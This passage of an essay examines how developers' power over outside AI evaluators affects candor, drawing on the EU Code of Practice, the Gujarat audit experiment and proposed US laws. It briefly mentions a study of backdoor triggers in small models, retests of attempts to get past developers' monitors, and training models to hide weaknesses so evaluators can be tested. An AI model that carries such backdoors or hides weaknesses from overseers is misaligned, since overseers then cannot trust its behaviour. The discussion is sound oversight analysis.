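Publishing the full evidence for a biological risk could increase that risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that transcripts of a developer's tests might contain hazardous details about specific pathogens or weaknesses in its safeguards.

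Cotra accepts that no evaluator can publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out the prompts and code. A network of government evaluators takes a similar view in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED). It recommends that evaluators share enough information for others to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. It is harder to settle who should decide when secrecy matters more than readers' ability to check the results. At present, the developer usually decides.

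Evaluators also need some privacy from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results without this privacy. For example, a developer that can read test questions as they arrive could train its model to pass them, or prepare its response before the evaluator has finished. A rule that made evaluators publish every question would create the same problem for future tests.

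### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union has come closest to a minimum-access rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. The Code's section on evaluators, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has different provisions for testing before and after release.

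| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified outsiders whom the developer appoints | An "adequate number" of outsiders, chosen by published criteria |
| Access | Adequate for the tests, including a version with few safeguards, written reasoning and internals where appropriate | Free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards |
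| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | No set period |
| Publication | Evaluators keep control of their findings, within their confidentiality obligations | The developer can delay findings by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
| Exceptions | The model is no riskier than one already assessed, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator | The model is no riskier than one already assessed |

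Much depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines only loosely as suitable and necessary for managing the risk, whether through "best practice", the "state of the art" or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues equate black-box access with best practice, grey-box access with the state of the art, and white-box access with more innovative methods, but a regulator might read the Code differently. The Code also defines best practice as what developers accept as best. If every developer gave evaluators only shallow access, that could help keep the legal minimum shallow.

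The Code doesn't require developers to give evaluators equal access, and developers still choose who tests a model before release. But they must explain that choice to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules, and describe the access they provided. If they use no outside evaluator, they must justify that too. The AI Office could therefore notice if a developer kept replacing its harshest evaluators. The public might not, because developers publish only summaries of the reports they send to the office.

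Most evaluators could not easily meet the Code's definition of independence, which requires that an outside evaluator have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The Code doesn't define operational dependence, and a strict lawyer might say that it includes METR's need for developers' permission. That reading would disqualify almost every evaluator with useful experience, so regulators are unlikely to adopt it.

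### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, couldn't enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers come from separate articles of the Act, which also let the Commission demand documents and order a developer to fix problems, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

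The law gives the Commission's own testers access, so they don't need a developer's goodwill and lack the incentive that might make METR or Apollo cautious. But Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

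Enforcement has so far consisted mainly of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers, had found the office very cooperative before then. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help employees who are afraid to speak to an evaluator.

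In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents they had had and how they had changed their safety practices, among other details (Uuk, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which reports these questions, also describes an open letter from three nonprofits. The letter complained that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' declarations about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Hugging Face attack supports the complaint. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, criticized the EU for learning of the attack from a company's blog post.

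The Commission's power to demand access could make developers more willing to give outside evaluators access, since a developer might prefer a tester it knows to an official who can fine it. That power could also make developers more guarded if they expect an evaluator's findings to become evidence against them. There has been too little enforcement to tell which effect is stronger.

### Safe harbors for independent researchers

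Many researchers test models uninvited, using ordinary customer accounts. They have no privileged access to lose, but a company can still restrict their accounts, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains, based on a review of seven major AI companies' policies. Many companies also block the kinds of requests that would expose safety problems. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon can be hard to distinguish from a criminal seeking the instructions.

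A safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue people who research its models in good faith or cut off their access. The Code of Practice contains a limited one, in which developers who sign the code agree not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against the outside evaluators they admit after a model's release. To qualify, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

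This protects an evaluator from a lawsuit or a blocked account. It probably doesn't stop a developer from punishing a harsh critic by not choosing them to test its next model, since that requires neither legal action nor cutting off existing access. The Code's published selection criteria might help the critic object, but the developer still judges the applications.

A broader safe harbor would mostly add evaluators. In the example, each would have a large random error, because they could test only released models with the safeguards on. But they would have little reason to please the developer, and people from universities and other fields might make different mistakes from the established groups. Their findings would come too late to affect a model's release, though they could still lead the developer to fix the model.

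### Small public "analog" models

In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a way for everyone to study a frontier model's small relative without access to the frontier model itself. Developers would have to release one for each frontier model, trained on the same data and then trained further to imitate the original. It would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the developer would publish it one to three months after deploying the original. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that a version with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

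Requiring developers to publish an analog of their best model would avoid some of the usual objections to publication rules. Anyone could download the analog and examine its internals, so an evaluator could be as blunt about it as CAISI was about DeepSeek. The developer would keep its best model secret, along with its training infrastructure and the finer details of its data.

The proposal depends on whether findings about a small model also hold for a large one. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters to misbehave whenever its input contained a certain trigger. They then found a change to its activations that stopped the misbehavior, and translated that change for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. It reduced how often the larger models responded to the trigger from nearly every time to less than 5% of the time. Another team transferred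 seven such changes from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

These results are promising, but in both experiments the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one. A frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues also have a stake in the idea, because all of them work at the AI company Martian and one of them led the first experiment.

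The experiments also test methods for controlling a model, not how dangerous it is. The original is far more capable than an analog, so it may be able to plan a cyberattack even if the analog can't. Studying an analog also wouldn't show how the developer monitors its agents or what its employees do when one misbehaves. Researchers could use analogs to develop better tests and to check some claims about how a developer's training methods affect behavior, but someone would still need access to the original to find out what it can do.

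## Ways to protect candor without equal access

Laws or contracts could reduce a developer's power over evaluators while still giving a few evaluators deep access. The strongest evidence that this can make reports more honest comes from a randomized experiment that tested a reform of pollution audits in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment covering plants that hired and paid private audit firms. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an audit of a typical textile plant should have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements and inventing the results, even though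 audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. The rest got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
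- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

Late in the second year, the researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system without warning their auditors. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

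| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Rechecked readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 59% of the rechecked particle readings exceeded the limit, but auditors reported only 7% above it. Across all pollutants, they falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%.

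In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them to than at the plants that had hired them. Honest people replacing dishonest ones can't explain that difference, so the change in incentives must have mattered. Whether METR's staff are trustworthy may likewise matter less than who can hire and dismiss them.

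Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator saved closure warnings and power cuts mostly for plants far over the limit, so plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report would have led to the harshest penalties.

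Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four parts caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all four. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and some parts would probably fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. If auditors were paid more but not rechecked, they could take the extra money and keep reporting falsely. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonuses began, even though the plants were getting cleaner, which suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate. But the bonuses began for all the auditors in the new system at once, so something else that changed that season could have contributed.

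### What would carry over to AI

Assigning evaluators at random removes the reward for leniency. Suppose a harsh report lowers an evaluator's chance of being invited back from 90% to 50%. If an outside body draws one of five qualified evaluators at random each time, the chance is 20% whatever the last report said. But a new team has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in fields where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, and AI is surely such a field.

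Rechecks would work for some findings. A second team could rerun a hacking test, or repeat an attempt to get past a developer's monitors. If it reran a random 20% of tests, and the first evaluator had slanted the results of five, it would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of rerunning at least one of those five.

However, Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit, and the state could close those that didn't, though some still filed nothing. The experiment mainly tested who should choose the auditor when an audit is compulsory. AI developers in most places have no such requirement. If a central fund sent an evaluator to a company that could turn it away, the evaluator would still have a reason to keep the company happy.

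### The comparison with bank examiners

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also cites the US law on bank examinations as a precedent for onsite work.

That law gives examiners powers that METR lacks. An examiner can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR lacks the staff and independence to act as a check.

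Examiners can be too gentle even when they have legal powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report drew on interviews with New York Fed staff and described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and employees who were afraid to speak up. People interviewed just after a crisis may exaggerate what could have been known beforehand, but these staff were describing their own institution.

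*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) measured leniency directly. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many US banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers could compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, which suggests that the leniency did harm.

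The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources explained some of the gap. The study mostly concerns examiners who visited smaller banks, so it can't show whether working permanently inside a large bank makes an examiner more lenient.

AI evaluators with a legal right of entry might no longer fear losing access, but they could still be lenient. A government evaluator worried about falling behind China might go easy on an American developer for much the same reason that a state examiner went easy on a local bank.

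Bank examiners' ratings of individual banks are also confidential, so examiners can be blunt without starting a run on a bank. Candor toward a regulator is useful if the regulator acts on it, but it doesn't help the public judge the risk, which is much of what AI evaluators hope to do.

### Conflict rules, contracts and a common fund

Proposals for AI evaluation mostly target one or two of the developer's powers.

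| Remedy | Pressure it would reduce | Pressure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Evaluators' investments, jobs and personal ties | The wish to be invited back |
| Standard terms for embedded evaluators | Arbitrary refusals and redactions | The developer's choice of evaluator |
| A common fund that assigns evaluators | The developer's control over selection and pay | Shared views and friendships in a small field |

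AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, belongs in the first row, but its employment question doesn't cover past jobs or job offers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It calls for evaluators to disclose all financial relationships, and for a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. The wait would make a developer's job offer less tempting to an evaluator.

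Share ownership is easier to regulate than friendship. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself. But applying those standards strictly would also exclude many of the people who know how to evaluate AI models.

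Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop for an auditor who accepts weaker terms. This would stop evaluators from competing by asking for less access, but they could still compete by being lenient. The proposal therefore includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. Gujarat's regulator formally had a similar power, but auditors still filed false reports. An overseer would probably need to recheck evaluators' work, not just their credentials. Kalkar and colleagues suggest reviewing a mix of randomly chosen assessments, high-stakes ones, and those that draw credible complaints.

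Charnock and colleagues focus on the contract between evaluator and developer. They recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that developers give a specific reason whenever they refuse a request. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators would say whether the redactions mattered. Serious concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body, and the developer would publish its response.

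The fixed schedule is one of the most useful parts of this proposal because readers would notice a missing quarterly report, whereas a company can silently withdraw from an assessment with no public deadline. The paper also discusses visits at times the evaluator chooses. In Gujarat, plants knew their audit dates in advance and could have run their pollution controls only on those days. A developer that knew when evaluators would test its monitors could prepare in the same way.

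Contracts have limits. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted its November assessment, but readers still couldn't see most of its best evidence. A developer can also decline to renew a contract. Anthropic now works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR, and says it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Having more evaluators gives readers more chances to compare findings, but it also makes each evaluator easier to replace.

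The plan by Kalkar and colleagues is the closest to the Gujarat experiment. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and an administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would choose each company's evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick its own. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work. They wouldn't earn more for a favorable result, or for finding more faults, since paying per fault would tempt them to exaggerate.

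Under the plan, a neutral authority would also make binding decisions in disputes over what a company must show the evaluator. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

A fund that pays for AI evaluations can protect candor only if companies are required to contribute. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms. The trust separates the board's money from the company, but the board still relies on Meta to add to it. If contributions to an AI fund were voluntary, its managers would have to worry about whether companies would contribute again.

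The plan has two weaknesses. Its administrator would choose among competing bids rather than draw names at random, so evaluators might try to please the administrator. The public would also get only a structured statement about each assessment and combined findings from many assessments, while the full report would go to the company, its overseers and, where necessary, regulators or courts. Evaluators might write more candidly under this system, but outsiders would have trouble confirming it.

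### Evaluators inside companies by law

Only legislation can stop a developer from refusing evaluators altogether. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2028, by auditors who are competent and financially independent of them. But Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring each developer to "retain" its auditor, which seems to leave the choice with the company. That is uncomfortably close to Gujarat's old system, in which the law required an audit and the plant picked the auditor. California's new law sets up a way to recognize independent evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them.

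The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organizations licensed through the Commerce Department. Two other proposals go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. None of the three had become law by early December.

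*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes similar legislation, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. A company bound by such a law could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by ending outside evaluation. It might still be able to replace a harsh evaluator with a milder one, depending on who appoints the evaluators.

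Making evaluations more consequential could also increase the pressure on evaluators. A company now loses some goodwill when METR criticizes its evidence, but it could lose months of revenue if a finding blocked a release. It would then have much more reason to argue over every sentence, or to offer a sympathetic evaluator a job.

Some critics distrust the plan because of who wrote it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related concern about Amodei's September essay, asking whether the industry should police itself and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. These objections don't show that legal access for evaluators would be a bad rule, but they are good reasons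 to look closely at the details, such as when a finding would lead to action. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic floated to Congress would have the government act only on an "imminent" risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it would not act if an evaluator found a serious danger that wasn't yet imminent.

Cost seems the easiest practical objection to answer. In Gujarat, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, against tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300. AI evaluations cost far more, but developers could pay for them through fees, as drug companies have paid for US government reviews of their products since 1992.

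Finding competent evaluators is a bigger problem. Kalkar and colleagues note that government salary caps could make it hard to attract experts, and that nobody yet accredits AI evaluators. Delay is also a problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Leading companies release a new model about every two months, so around nine generations could appear before the evaluators arrived.

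I worry most about political control, because it could replace one source of pressure with another. All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI. The White House could try to silence evaluators inside companies, as it reportedly did with CAISI's public reports. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators needn't be part of the government. That would help, but legislators would still give it its powers.

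### What these remedies can't fix

In Gujarat, a second team could check whether the auditor had told the truth by measuring the same chimney, but estimates of catastrophic risk can't be rechecked that way.

Planting known faults in models would help a little. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether its inspector reports the change. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work. For example, a developer could train a model to hide a particular weakness, and an overseer could check whether the evaluator found and reported it. This would test both skill and candor, but only for faults someone thought to plant.

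Independence from developers also wouldn't make evaluators neutral. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, argues that the press and social media reward frightening findings, and that developers can benefit from them too, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. It adds that many evaluators share funders with groups that lobby for more evaluation. An independent evaluator might therefore still exaggerate a risk to please funders or the press. Random assignment wouldn't help if most qualified evaluators had the same funders and views about AI.

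These remedies also cannot make people act on a candid report. The same essay warns that when alarming results have no consequences, everyone learns to ignore the next ones. Gujarat's worst polluters reduced their pollution because the regulator was willing to cut off their electricity.
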